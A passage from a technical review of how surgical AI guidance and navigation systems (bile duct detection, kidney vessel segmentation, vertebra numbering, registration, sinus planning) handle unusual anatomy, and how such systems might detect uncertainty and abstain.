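| GoNoGoNet, F1 for No-Go zones | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| EndoDigest, clips good enough to judge the critical view | 91% | 75% |
| Feature-pyramid network, mean overlap | 0.96 | not scored, but it missed many structures |

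EndoDigest finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and saves a short clip for later review. The 91% figure comes from 100 videos, and the 75% figure comes from 144 clips recorded at four centres.

The feature-pyramid network had the highest score, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.96. IoU is the area that the model and the expert both marked, divided by the area that either of them marked. The developers split a public dataset at random by image. Neighbouring frames from one operation can be nearly identical, so this split could put almost the same picture in both the training set and the test set. The network also had the most obvious failure, leaving out substantial parts of the anatomy on private images from elsewhere. Those images had no expert labels, so the network has no IoU score on them.

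Some systems perform well on videos they weren't trained on. Cosma and colleagues cite a two-hospital model for single-incision surgery that had F1 scores of 0.966 for safe regions and 0.923 for hazardous ones on such videos.

Video guidance is particularly weak at detecting ducts because they are small. The first version of the Oita system had an average precision of 0.320 for the common bile duct and 0.074 for the cystic duct. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the structures with fewer false alarms. A more recent comparison used a stricter version of the measure, which also requires the detector's boxes to fit the structures closely. Every model scored below 25% for the cystic duct, the cystic artery and the cystic plate (the layer between gallbladder and liver). *CasCVS-Net* (2026) still describes small, safety-critical structures as hard to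 locate and segment.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark covering many kinds of operation, shows how few examples of ducts a model may get. Its most common bile duct class appears in 3.2% of training frames, from 10 of 70 videos. Two other duct classes each appear in fewer than 1% of frames, from one or two videos. The benchmark scores all three as "bile duct", so a model loses no points for the classic surgical error of mistaking one duct for another.

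These results show that the models transfer poorly to new hospitals and often miss small structures, but they don't directly test performance on anatomical variants. A model that struggles with ordinary cystic ducts would probably struggle with an unusual one too, though the results don't measure how much worse it would do.

### Fluorescence

The liver passes the dye indocyanine green into bile, where it glows under near-infrared light. The dye can reveal a duct that ordinary video doesn't show, though thick or inflamed tissue weakens the signal. One group trained a detector on images from 113 operations that used the dye. Its average precision was 0.864 for the common bile duct and 0.698 for the cystic duct, far better than the early Oita scores, although the tests differed.

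The group also tested the detector on short video clips. Sensitivity here means the share of clips with a visible common bile duct in which the detector found one, and it was 99%. Specificity, the share of clips without the duct in which the detector correctly found none, was 19%. Cosma and colleagues worked out the counts behind these percentages:

| | Detector found the duct | Detector found no duct |
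|---|---|---|
| Duct in the clip (468) | 465 | 3 |
| No duct in the clip (31) | 25 | 6 |

The detector was right in 471 of 499 clips, or 94%, but a program that always reported a duct would have been right in 468. The 19% in the bottom row is a rough figure because it comes from only 31 clips, but the detector clearly tended to report the duct when it wasn't there.

For a patient with unusual ducts, this could lead to the wrong-name error. If a detector reports a common bile duct in most clips that don't show one, it must be labeling something else. That might be harmless tissue or another duct, and the review doesn't say which. Surgeons who see the label in the wrong place may also stop looking for the real duct.

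### Checking the critical view

Another group of models assesses whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. To count the structures entering the gallbladder correctly, these models must recognize each one. *CasCVS-Net* first draws boxes around structures, then uses the boxes to guide its outlines, and assesses the critical view from features inside those outlines. If the first step misses an extra vessel, a model like this may never outline it separately and could pass a view with three structures as one with two.

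*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) defines a false confirmation as a model's approval of a view that most of an independent panel would reject. The standard safeguard is to set the model's threshold on separate test cases so that false confirmations stay within a chosen limit on average. An average limit does not protect a small group. If the limit is 5% of videos, the model may wrongly approve up to 50 in 1,000. If ten of those videos are of patients with a stray duct, the model could wrongly approve all ten and still meet the limit.

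Live tests have included very few inadequate views. In one trial of 40 planned operations, the model's assessment matched the surgeon's on 33 of 34 adequate views and all six inadequate ones. Six is too few to rule out frequent false confirmations, because a model that wrongly approved 39% of inadequate views would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all six right.

The surgeon's report is also a doubtful standard for judging a model. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study in which operation notes recorded the critical view in 72% of cases, while reviewers who watched the videos found it in 35.2%. A model whose output matched the surgeons' reports perfectly could therefore be reproducing their mistakes.

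### The state of the evidence

In their September 2026 review, which covers work published up to 15 August, Cosma and colleagues found no study that had randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to surgery with or without AI and compared clinical outcomes. Of the 39 reports they reviewed, 24 had only offline or internal results, and none showed fewer bile duct injuries.

The 39 reports also come from fewer than 39 independent projects. Eight are from the Oita programme and its successors, and another eight are from a group of related projects in Strasbourg. These teams build on their own earlier systems and data, so a type of patient missing from one paper can also be missing from the next.

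Even the live studies mostly show that the equipment works. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ran several models during three gallbladder removals and counted technical malfunctions, finding none. They hid the output from the surgeons so that it could not affect the operations. The most advanced study in the review followed a system called SurgSmart after three hospitals adopted it. Critical view scores improved for 15 of 18 surgeons, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure injuries.

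Major bile duct injuries are so rare that studies of this size could not have detected a rise or fall in their rate, so this is weak evidence of benefit and not evidence of harm.

### The argument from a safe plane

Sonoda and colleagues offer a reason why unusual ducts might not matter much. Their system follows the Tokyo Guidelines 2018 instead of trying to identify the ducts. The guidelines tell surgeons to begin on the peritoneum (the thin lining) over the neck of the gallbladder, stay on the gallbladder's surface throughout, and work above a line between two landmarks on the liver. According to the paper, these principles are meant to give a safe plane of dissection whatever the anatomical variation. A surgeon who stays on the gallbladder wall shouldn't cut a duct that runs somewhere else.

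Guidance based on liver landmarks and the plane of the gallbladder's surface handles rare anatomy better than a model trained on a dozen examples of unusual ducts. A liver landmark can be in its usual place even when the ducts are not. The plane is also easier for the software to find, because it has to recognise the gallbladder's surface in every patient instead of a duct it has hardly ever seen.

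The same paper states that rare variations remain untested. Its test set had ten patients. If a variant occurs in 1% of people, there is about a 90% chance that none of ten randomly chosen patients will have it.

The plane's safety also may not carry over to the software. The alert zone's upper border depends on a third landmark, the junction of the gallbladder and the cystic duct, which can be unusual too. The annotators couldn't see this junction in frames from before the dissection, so they drew it where they imagined it to be, partly from pictures of the same patient after the surgeon had exposed it. The model doesn't have those later pictures when it marks a new patient, so it has to infer the junction's position from what was usual in its training data.

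The overlay's intersection over union (IoU) with the expert's alert zone was about 0.70. If the two zones are the same size, about 17% of the expert's zone lies outside the model's. An error at the edge of the zone, where the surgeon decides whether to cut, would matter more than one deep inside it.

Some variants lie on the recommended plane. A duct may run against the gallbladder wall or drain directly into the gallbladder, and even a surgeon who follows the wall perfectly will reach that duct. The surgeon also has to leave the plane to clip and cut the cystic duct, and the overlay doesn't show which tube that is, so the surgeon still needs the critical view at that point.

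Unusual ducts seem to make surgery more dangerous in ordinary practice. *The Frequency of Anatomical Variants of the Bile Ducts* cites hepatic duct injury as 3.2 to 8.4 times more frequent in patients with variant ducts outside the liver, but calls the research on this link insufficient. It is unclear how many of the surgeons stayed on the safe plane, so the figure doesn't refute the safe-plane argument. Researchers could test the argument by running the system on recordings of patients with known variants and checking whether any duct lies outside the alert zone.

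### Direct tests in kidneys

Direct tests on variants are rare even outside surgery. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) introduces a set of medical images of rare anatomy for testing general-purpose AI models, and reports that nobody had systematically evaluated such models on naturally occurring variants before.

The clearest surgical example comes from kidney scans. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Three‐Dimensional Reconstruction Model of Renal Vasculature*, Brusa, Bertolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the kidney's arteries and veins on CT. Surgeons can use the resulting 3D model to plan how to remove a tumour, including which arteries to clamp. If the model left out an extra artery, that artery would keep supplying blood after the surgeon clamped the others.

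The team had scans from 97 patients and used 68 for training and 29 for testing. Sixteen test patients had one artery and one vein. The other thirteen had an extra vessel, a second artery in twelve cases. The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that both the model and the expert marked, divided by the sum of the volumes each marked. The team also measured how far apart the two outlines were, ignoring the largest 5% of distances.

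| Measure | One artery and one vein (16 patients) | Extra vessel (13 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, arteries | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Dice, veins | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Distance, arteries | 5.6 mm | 7.4 mm |
| Distance, veins | 8.0 mm | 9.6 mm |

Every measure was worse in patients with an extra vessel, but the groups were small and the team made this comparison after seeing the overall results. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in artery scores, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from just above zero to about 0.10. The difference in vein scores could easily be due to chance.

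The modest gap may also be a best case, because 21 of the 68 patients in the training set (31%) had an extra vessel, which gave the network plenty of examples. In Huang's simulation of blood flow in the brain, a classifier trained only on the standard artery layout located blockages with an accuracy of 0.19 to 0.42 on six variant layouts. After training on the variants as well, it reached 0.32 to 0.77, compared with 0.80 on the standard layout. It recovered best when an artery was narrow and worst when a connecting artery was missing. The task is very different from outlining kidneys, and the patients were simulated, but the result suggests that a change in a vessel's route is harder to learn than a change in its size.

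The Dice score may also understate the danger. Suppose an extra artery makes up 10% of the total artery volume, and a model misses it but outlines everything else perfectly. The score is 2 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.95, which is higher than the average in either group. A count of the extra arteries the model found would be more useful to a surgeon. Brusa and colleagues plan to add a measure of this kind but do not report one.

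Software can also delete a vessel after the network has detected it. To remove specks, the kidney program deletes isolated fragments smaller than 25.6 cubic millimetres, about the volume of an artery 2 mm wide and 8 mm long. The team chose this limit to preserve small extra branches, but if the network detected a faint artery only in short pieces, the clean-up could erase it.

Video guidance for kidney surgery has been tested less. den Boer and colleagues describe a 2015 method that used pulsation to look for vessels, including extra ones, in recordings of 15 robot-assisted operations. It needed no training examples, so it had no learned assumptions about where an artery should run. Its average Dice score was only 0.50, and that average also includes the kidney, tumours and main vessels. *Utilising artificial intelligence to identify surgical anatomy during laparoscopic donor nephrectomy*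 describes a trained model tested on four videos. The model did worst on the ureter, which carries urine to the bladder.

### Lungs, liver and thyroid

Lung surgery provides the best evidence that AI can help with unusual anatomy. To remove one segment of a lung, a surgeon has to find the vessels that supply it. *Advances in the Application of Three‐Dimensional Reconstruction in Thoracic Surgery* puts the frequency of variants in these vessels at over 30%. Surgeons identify the variants with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary CT slices and 85–87% on 3D models. *Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence in Three-Dimensional Reconstruction of Medical Imaging* cites a study in which AI-built models improved accuracy in identifying variants by 8% and reduced errors by 41%.

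These figures measure how surgeons perform with the software, which bears more directly on patients than a pixel score does. They also show that a trained model doesn't necessarily lead surgeons to expect textbook anatomy. The results are probably better here because CT records vessels deep inside the lung, whereas a camera records only the surface. Surgeons with a 3D model still misidentified roughly one variant in seven.

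*Application Value of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Three-dimensional Reconstruction in Planning Thoracoscopic Segmentectomy* used videos of lung operations on 38 patients to compare the software with what surgeons found. This is a better standard than another person's outline of the same scan. The AI model had found 292 of the 303 vessels and airways involved (96.4%), and a conventional 3D program had found 296. The AI missed four of 124 arteries and seven of 101 veins, but no airways. The 96.4% rate would be less reassuring if the missed vessels were mostly unusual ones.

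Other lung studies do not test patients with unusual anatomy separately. Mank, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based pulmonary vessel segmentation*, tested their network on 20 scans and reported average Dice scores of 0.91 to 0.92. They attribute the low minimum score for the right lung artery to variation in how it branches, and leave patients with anatomical anomalies to future work. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* cites 97–98% accuracy for naming vessels and airways in selected groups of patients. It warns that software trained on typical arrangements may misclassify small or stray branches.

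A Korean group has applied AI to video of liver operations on living donors, in which the surgeon must divide the bile duct at the right place. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reports that a model trained on 30 videos with fluorescent dye had a Dice score of 0.73 for the ducts but only 0.43 for the place to cut. A later model located the fork in the bile duct with a Dice score of 0.47, yet the group judged 93.3% of the model's predictions clinically accurate. The Dice score measures overlap, which can be poor for a small target even when the prediction is close enough to be useful. Bile duct variants are common enough that the 30 videos probably included several, but the review gives no separate results for them.

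A nerve variant near the thyroid seems likely to cause trouble for video models. The nerve that controls the voice box normally loops down into the chest and comes back up beside the windpipe. In about 0.5–1.5% of patients, the right nerve skips the loop and crosses the neck almost horizontally. *Dissecting and stimulating instruments in thyroid surgery* warns that surgeons are more likely to cut this nerve if they dissect as though it took the usual course.

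*Modern Surgical Techniques of Thyroidectomy* describes a nerve-finding model built from 277 photographs of 130 patients. The model had difficulty with nerves that were thin, irregular or poorly exposed. Even if every photograph had shown the right side, the 130 patients would probably include only one or two with the horizontal nerve, and possibly none. Surgeons can already find this nerve before seeing it by touching the tissue with a stimulating probe and watching for a muscle response.

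## What scan-based navigation does with unusual bones, vertebrae and sinuses

Scan-based navigation doesn't need to guess at hidden anatomy as much as video guidance does, but it can still mislead a surgeon whose patient has unusual bones. The software may draw a bone with a more typical shape than it has, or label a vertebra as the one next to it. Surgeons normally check navigation by touching a known point with a tracked instrument, but this may not reveal either mistake because it mainly tests whether the scan lines up with the patient.

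### Registration

Registration by points starts with matched pairs. In each pair, p is the position of a point on the patient and q is the position of the same point on the scan. With N pairs, the software looks for the rotation R and the translation t that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ ‖q − (Rp + t)‖²

This is the average squared distance between the paired points after the move. *LARK* (2026), which describes a low-cost tracking system, uses a standard solution that begins by shifting both sets of points so that their centres coincide. The fiducial registration error is the square root of the remaining average, where "fiducials" are the matched points or markers.

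The surgeon needs a different number, the target registration error, which is the distance between where the display puts the surgical target and where the target really is. Navigation systems typically display some measure of the fit at the markers, but a good fit doesn't mean that the target error is small. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, showed that if the errors in locating the markers are random and normally distributed, the fit for a given patient carries no information about the error at that patient's target. Errors that aren't random can be worse. If stickers on the skin have all slid 3 mm in the same direction since the scan, they will fit perfectly and the target will be 3 mm off.

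Engineers can estimate the typical target error from the layout of the markers. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a page of university course notes, gives the formula:

target error² ≈ (marker error² / N) × (1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

The marker error is the typical error in locating one marker. Each d is the target's distance from one of three perpendicular axes through the centre of the markers, and each f is the markers' typical distance from that axis. With four markers, a marker error of 2 mm and every f equal to 40 mm, the expected error is 1.0 mm for a target at the centre and 2.3 mm for a target 100 mm from the centre along one of the axes. The expected error at the markers is 1.4 mm in both cases.

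These formulas include no anatomical terms, so registration with markers should be as accurate for a patient with an unusual skull as for anyone else. According to the course notes, developers can therefore test this kind of registration on plastic models.

In surface matching, a surgeon or a laser scanner collects many points from the skin or bone. An algorithm pairs each one with the nearest point on the scan's surface, calculates the move that best aligns the pairs, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, recommend surface matching for faster procedures but still regard invasive markers, such as screws in the skull, as the gold standard.

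Surface matching is less accurate when the surgeon can reach less of the surface. *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible* (2026) reported a median target error on a lower jaw of 4.05 mm with the jaw fully exposed, 6.10 mm with the teeth and the nearby surface exposed, and 7.10 mm with the teeth alone. The study did not vary the anatomy. An unusual shape may help the algorithm, since a distinctive bump is easier to match than a smooth curve, as long as the computer model shows the patient's own surface. If segmentation has smoothed the bump away, the algorithm will match the patient's bone to an inaccurate model.

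Even a very good registration can't correct a wrong model. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, an expert white paper, warns that a low target error doesn't necessarily mean the anatomy matches.

### Statistical shape models

Some software fills in missing or blurred bone with a statistical shape model, a compact description of how a bone varies between people. To build one, a developer marks the same points on many scanned bones, aligns the bones and averages the points. This gives the mean shape. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the main patterns in which the bones depart from the mean. These patterns are called modes. One might lengthen the whole bone, and another might widen one end. The model describes any new bone as:

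shape = mean shape + b₁ × mode 1 + b₂ × mode 2 + …

The weights b₁, b₂ and so on set how much of each mode to add. Developers usually limit each weight, often to within three standard deviations of the mean, so that noisy data can't produce an unrealistic bone shape.

That limit is the most explicit form of a learned prior. Suppose a single mode controls a bone dimension that averages 50 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The largest value the model can draw is 50 + 3 × 3 = 59 mm. If a patient's bone measures 62 mm, the model draws it 3 mm too small, even from a perfectly sharp scan. A surgeon who relied on the drawing to choose an implant or a drilling depth would be using the wrong measurement.

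If a mode is normally distributed, about 1 patient in 370 will exceed a limit of three standard deviations from the mean. But a model may have many modes, and with 20 independent ones, about 5% of patients would exceed the limit on at least one. Unusual anatomy can also fall outside the modes, since they contain only the kinds of variation found in the training bones. For example, a model of five lumbar vertebrae can't represent a spine with six, whatever weights are chosen.

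A segmentation network has no such limit and can trace the 62 mm bone at its full length if the scan is clear. If metal or movement has blurred the edge, its estimate may shift towards the usual length, as in the Bayes example when the image was ambiguous. The network is more flexible, but its errors are harder to anticipate. An engineer can program a warning for any patient who reaches the shape model's 59 mm limit, but no setting in the network records how far its outline can depart from typical anatomy.

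### Vertebra numbering

Vertebrae are named by their position in the spine, so one unusual vertebra can change the names of many others. If a patient has six lumbar vertebrae and a program counts up from the sacrum, the fused bone at the base of the spine, with only five lumbar names, it labels the sixth vertebra L5, the fifth L4, and so on up the spine. If a radiologist who counted from the top has reported a damaged disc between L4 and L5, the program's "L4–L5" is one level too low. A surgeon who relies on that label will go to the wrong disc, even if the outlines and registration are perfect.

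The safest way to number the vertebrae is to count down from the second neck vertebra on a scan of the whole spine, but Schwing and colleagues point out that surgeons usually plan lumbar operations on scans that don't reach the neck. They cite estimates that 10–29% of people have a transitional vertebra at the base of the lumbar spine, one that looks partly lumbar and partly sacral. Such a vertebra makes counting up from the bottom unreliable.

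*Reliability of the L3 Transverse Process as a Landmark* (Jankowski, Maślanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 of 499 trauma patients (9.8%) had an unusual number of thoracic or lumbar vertebrae. The team also tested a way to identify the third lumbar vertebra (L3) on scans that show too little of the spine to count the vertebrae. L3 often has the longest transverse processes, the bony wings on either side, so a surgeon might find it by looking for the longest pair. This rule, which involves no AI, worked in 84% of selected patients with twelve thoracic vertebrae but in only three of the ten with eleven, who are among the patients who most need it.

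Researchers have measured how software handles these spines since VerSe, a pair of public contests for programs that label and outline vertebrae on CT. *A Computed Tomography Vertebral Segmentation Dataset with Anatomical Variations* (Liebl, Schinz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2019 entries did well on normal anatomy but failed on variants that were rare in the training data. That year's training set had two spines with a sixth lumbar vertebra. The hidden test set had one, and almost every entry failed on it.

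For 2020, the organisers searched hospital records for variants and assembled 300 patients, half chosen for unusual anatomy. The best entry identified 95.6% of vertebrae on average, and some entries could now recognise a sixth lumbar vertebra. Entries based purely on deep learning did clearly better than the few that used statistical shape models.

The 2026 results for VERIDAH, the program by Möller and colleagues, are much better than those of the older methods it was tested against:

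| Scan and program | Every vertebra correct | Unusual thoracic counts recognised | Unusual lumbar counts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, Meng's method | 77.8% | 11.1% | 61.1% |
| CT, VERIDAH | 99.2% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| MRI, SpineNetV2 | 91.5% | 0% | 83.7% |
| MRI, TotalSpineSeg | 94.2% | 27.6% | 83.0% |
| MRI, VERIDAH | 98.3% | 87.8% | 94.5% |

Part of the improvement comes from changing what the network learns to recognise. VERIDAH has no category for thirteenth thoracic vertebrae because they are too rare to make a good one. For each vertebra, the network estimates the name, the region of the spine, whether the vertebra lies at a border between regions, and whether it is fully visible. Nearly every spine in the training data includes a last thoracic vertebra, whatever its number, so the network has many examples of that border. A second program then searches for the sequence of names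 that best fits all the estimates, allowing 11 to 13 thoracic and four to six lumbar vertebrae. If the best sequence has two T12s in a row, the program renames the second one T13.

The team also tested simpler versions on CT. A network that only named each vertebra separately got the whole spine right in 73.4% of patients. Adding the sequence search raised this to 95.6% but lowered recognition of unusual numbers of thoracic vertebrae from 74% to 63%. Adding the other estimates raised that recognition to 96%, though few of the test patients had unusual numbers.

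VERIDAH's scores also depend on favourable conditions. The researchers gave the program the location of every vertebra, and every CT scan included the first thoracic vertebra, which a lumbar planning scan would not. When they cropped the scans, the program was worse at recognising unusual thoracic counts in the shortest ones. When they deleted one vertebra from each CT patient's list of locations and allowed the program to leave gaps in its labelling, it labelled 85% of patients entirely correctly but recognised only 47% of unusual lumbar counts.

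The programs define a thoracic vertebra differently. Liebl and colleagues generally called a vertebra lumbar if both its ribs were shorter than 38 mm. Möller and colleagues called a vertebra thoracic if it had a true rib of any length. *Deep learning–based automatic measurement of spinal alignment and implant detection*, which describes a program for curved spines, fixed the number of thoracic vertebrae at twelve regardless of ribs.

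If a patient has 30 mm ribs on the vertebra below the usual twelve thoracic ones, that vertebra would be L1 under the first and last of these rules and T13 under Möller's. The number of every lumbar vertebra below it would also differ by one. Each program could score perfectly on its own test and still disagree with a radiologist's report that followed another rule.

When vertebrae can't be counted, their shape may help identify them. Using 1,485 vertebrae, Schwing and colleagues could tell the last thoracic vertebra from the first lumbar one by shape alone with 97.3% accuracy. Most of these vertebrae probably came from ordinary spines, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy in borderline cases. Another option is to detect the variant itself. In *Automated Detection of Lumbosacral Transitional Vertebrae on Plain Lumbar Radiographs*, Kwak, Ro and Kang (2025) set out to train a model to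 do this on ordinary X-rays. Detecting a transitional vertebra could at least prompt the surgical team to get a scan of the whole spine.

An error in naming the vertebrae on the planning scan can carry over into surgery. Schwing and colleagues describe LevelCheck, software that aligns an X-ray taken during surgery with the earlier CT and projects the vertebra names onto it. At present, people place those names by hand and the surgeon verifies them. If a program assigned the names instead, LevelCheck could project shifted names as precisely as correct ones.

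### Sinus surgery

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones of the face and the base of the skull. Surgeons usually operate on them through the nostrils with an endoscope, a thin tube that carries a camera. The ethmoid sinuses lie between the eye sockets, just below the brain. Further back, the internal carotid artery, one of the brain's main blood supplies, runs along the side wall of the sphenoid sinus. The bone separating the sinuses from these structures can be well under a millimetre thick.

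These walls vary a lot between patients. The skull base dips beside the roof of the ethmoid sinuses, forming a groove that holds the nerves of smell. Surgeons use the Keros classification to grade the groove's depth, from 1–3 mm in the shallowest type to 8–16 mm in the deepest. A deep groove leaves a taller strip of very thin bone within reach of the instruments, and the left and right sides may differ. In some patients, part of the bone over the carotid artery is missing, so only soft tissue separates the artery from the sinus. A partition inside the sphenoid sinus may also attach to the bone over the artery, and twisting it off can injure the artery.

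Thin bone is hard to segment. If a wall is 0.2 mm thick and a CT voxel is 0.6 mm wide, the scanner blends the bone with whatever lies on either side. A simple density threshold may then show a hole in an intact wall. A network trained mostly on intact walls may mark bone where the patient has none.

Suppose planning software keeps every path at least 3 mm from the carotid artery, but the network has drawn the artery's near edge 2 mm too far from the sinus. The true clearance is 1 mm. If registration then puts the instrument 1.5 mm closer to the artery than the display shows, the tip can enter the artery while the screen still shows 3 mm of clearance. A registration error of 1.5 mm is not unusual. Taleb and colleagues report that surgeons consider errors above 2 mm unacceptable in stereotactic procedures, which steer an instrument to a point in the brain. The limit is 0.5 mm for cochlear implant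 surgery, which involves drilling through a gap about 4.7 mm wide next to the facial nerve.

The surgeon could catch this mistake by looking at the original CT slices, where the artery may be visible without the network's outline. Touching a bony landmark with the instrument wouldn't reveal it, because the false outline is fixed to the scan and moves with it. The allegations against TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system, also involve sinus surgery, but the arithmetic applies to any planner that relies on a segmented artery. A direct test would run the planner on patients known to have missing bone over the artery, then measure the true clearance of each proposed path.

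### Current devices

Surgical Theater's SpineAR shows the surgeon a 3D model of the patient's spine with planned screws, on a monitor or in a headset. In September 2025, the company began recalling software version SPR.1.2.0. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Surgical Theater* (2025) attributes the recall to a software anomaly. Applying large rotations while aligning two sets of images in the 2D view could leave the second set misaligned with the first. The notice doesn't mention unusual anatomy, and it lists the cause as under investigation by the company.

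Surgical Theater corrected the software to apply rotations about the three axes consistently. The result of rotating an image about two axes depends on which rotation comes first, and the difference between the two results grows with the angle. That may be why the fault appeared only with large rotations. In the meantime, the company told hospitals to check the alignment in the 3D view.

The recalled version didn't use AI to outline vertebrae either. An FDA summary (2025) lists that function as new in the next version, SPR.2.0.0, which the agency cleared on 29 September 2025. The recall is evidence that a navigation system can make ordinary geometric errors, but it doesn't count as a failure of AI or a failure on rare anatomy.

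A recall of the shoulder navigation system ARVIS in the same month did involve AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARVIS* (2025) describes an issue with the AI planning software that might leave an implant misaligned or reduce the patient's range of movement. The agency attributed the issue to software change control, or how the maker managed changes to its software. The maker withdrew the affected plans and asked surgeons to plan those operations again. The notice doesn't link the problem to unusual shoulders.

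The new version of SpineAR is more relevant to anatomical variants. Its network works up the spine from the bottom, outlining one vertebra at a time and recording those it has already found. Surgical Theater trained the CT model on 1,244 scans from VerSe 2020 and TotalSegmentator. VerSe has a label for a sixth lumbar vertebra but TotalSegmentator doesn't, so unless the company reconciled the labels, the network may have learned from inconsistent labels for spines with that extra vertebra.

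In testing on 95 CT scans, the new model's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.912 across 1,193 vertebrae. The FDA summary also reports a "mean labeling error of 0.043" without explaining the measure. If it is the share of vertebrae given the wrong name, about 51 were mislabeled. These errors could be scattered across many patients, or they could come from about four patients with every vertebra labeled one level off, which would be far more dangerous.

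The summary reports consistent performance across age, sex and place of origin but gives no separate result for patients with transitional or extra vertebrae. The company's test scans probably included such patients, because some of the scans came from the VerSe collection.

TESSA, the knee navigation system, uses a trained network, which Smith+Nephew (2026) describes as cloud-based, to model the thigh bone before surgery. During the operation, the system tracks markers fixed temporarily inside the joint. If the network gave an unusual thigh bone a more ordinary shape, even accurate tracking would position the planned tunnel on the wrong model. Nothing public shows that this has happened.

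The FDA's (2026) order authorising TESSA limits its use to first-time reconstructions of the anterior cruciate ligament in patients aged 18 and over, where the surgeon can refer to rigid bony structures. For devices of this type, the order requires accuracy tests in a realistic model, such as a cadaver or an animal, and labelling that describes conditions that may affect accuracy. None of the requirements mentions anatomical variants. The order doesn't report test results, so it doesn't show whether Smith+Nephew tested the system on unusual knees.

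## Can a system recognise unusual anatomy and decline to guide?

A program can recognise a variant if its developers trained it to, as VERIDAH does with extra vertebrae. Detecting a variant missing from the training data is much harder, and no published study seems to have measured how often a guidance system can do this on surgical video. A system that could do it might then abstain, or withhold output that is likely to be wrong.

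A system needs a signal to trigger abstention. Low confidence, poor image quality and unfamiliar anatomy are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. Smoke drifting over ordinary ducts makes the image poor, although the anatomy is familiar. Confidence can be low on a sharp image of ordinary fat if two labels score almost equally. A system may also label a stray duct "cystic duct" with 97% confidence in a sharp, well-lit view. If it checked only confidence and image quality, it would display that label without a warning.

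### Calibration

To check a model's calibration, developers sort test cases into bands by confidence, then compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The two should match. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites research that found that modern networks, including ones that outline organs, are overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fixed number before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by a number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so the method can't correct a wrong label.

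A model can be perfectly calibrated across all patients and still be wrong about every patient in a rare group. Suppose it names a duct with 95% confidence in each of 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a variant. If it is right in 950 of the 990 typical patients and wrong in all ten with the variant, its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because there is no overall gap between confidence and accuracy to correct.

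A network's confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instruments in gallbladder surgery. When it labelled a tool as a grasper in ordinary test images, its confidence averaged 79%. On video of robotic kidney operations in pigs, which used tools that were not in its training data, its confidence in the same label averaged 94%. The network had to choose from a fixed list, and it tended to label a tool as a grasper if nothing else on the list fitted.

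### Disagreement among models

Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a network on different selections of scans and tested them on 500 CT and MRI scans from an outside collection. They counted an outline as failed if its Dice score was below 0.7, and used the AUROC to measure how well disagreement separated failed outlines from good ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

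Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for a single network's uncertainty. A person who reviewed only the 20% most uncertain outlines would have caught 75% or 81% of the failures, depending on the network design. But the method couldn't flag structures that the network had missed entirely (75 with one design and 88 with the other), because a missing outline has no uncertainty to measure. For the same reason, it wouldn't flag an extra artery that the software never drew.

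The five models may also agree on a wrong answer. If they were all trained on patients with one cystic duct on the usual course, they could all give an unusual duct the same wrong label.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a robot that can return control to the surgeon when its predictions are uncertain. Before each movement, its software compares the spread among several predicted actions with the spread recorded in familiar conditions. If a statistical test at the 5% level finds the spread abnormal, the robot hands over control. Even if the test works as designed, about one familiar situation in 20 would also trigger a handover.

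### Distance from the training data

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. Developers can record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, expresses this distance in standard deviations and accounts for features that rise and fall together. If a feature averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average.

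Gutbrod's team compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The best one combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. It scored an AUROC of 0.97 when separating familiar gallbladder images from videos with unfamiliar instruments, although some of those videos also showed gallbladder surgery. It scored only 0.65 on gallbladder images with smoke. Methods based on confidence averaged 0.34 on pig operations, worse than guessing.

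The best method seems to react mainly to an image's style, such as its colours and edges. On microscope images of tumours, it worked almost perfectly when the new images came from another species, scanner and institution, but much less well when they showed a different type of cell from the same species, scanner and institution. It would have the same difficulty with a patient who has a stray duct and is filmed with the hospital's usual camera.

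The developers also tuned the method with examples of unfamiliar images, but there may be no examples of a very rare variant.

### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to train a network to redraw images of normal anatomy. Given an abnormal image, the network should produce a normal-looking version that differs from the original where the anatomy is abnormal. *AREPAS* (2025) compares the two versions patch by patch to find infections on chest CT and strokes on brain MRI. Compared with similar methods, it improved the overlap between the detected and true areas of disease by 1.9% on CT and 4.4% on MRI.

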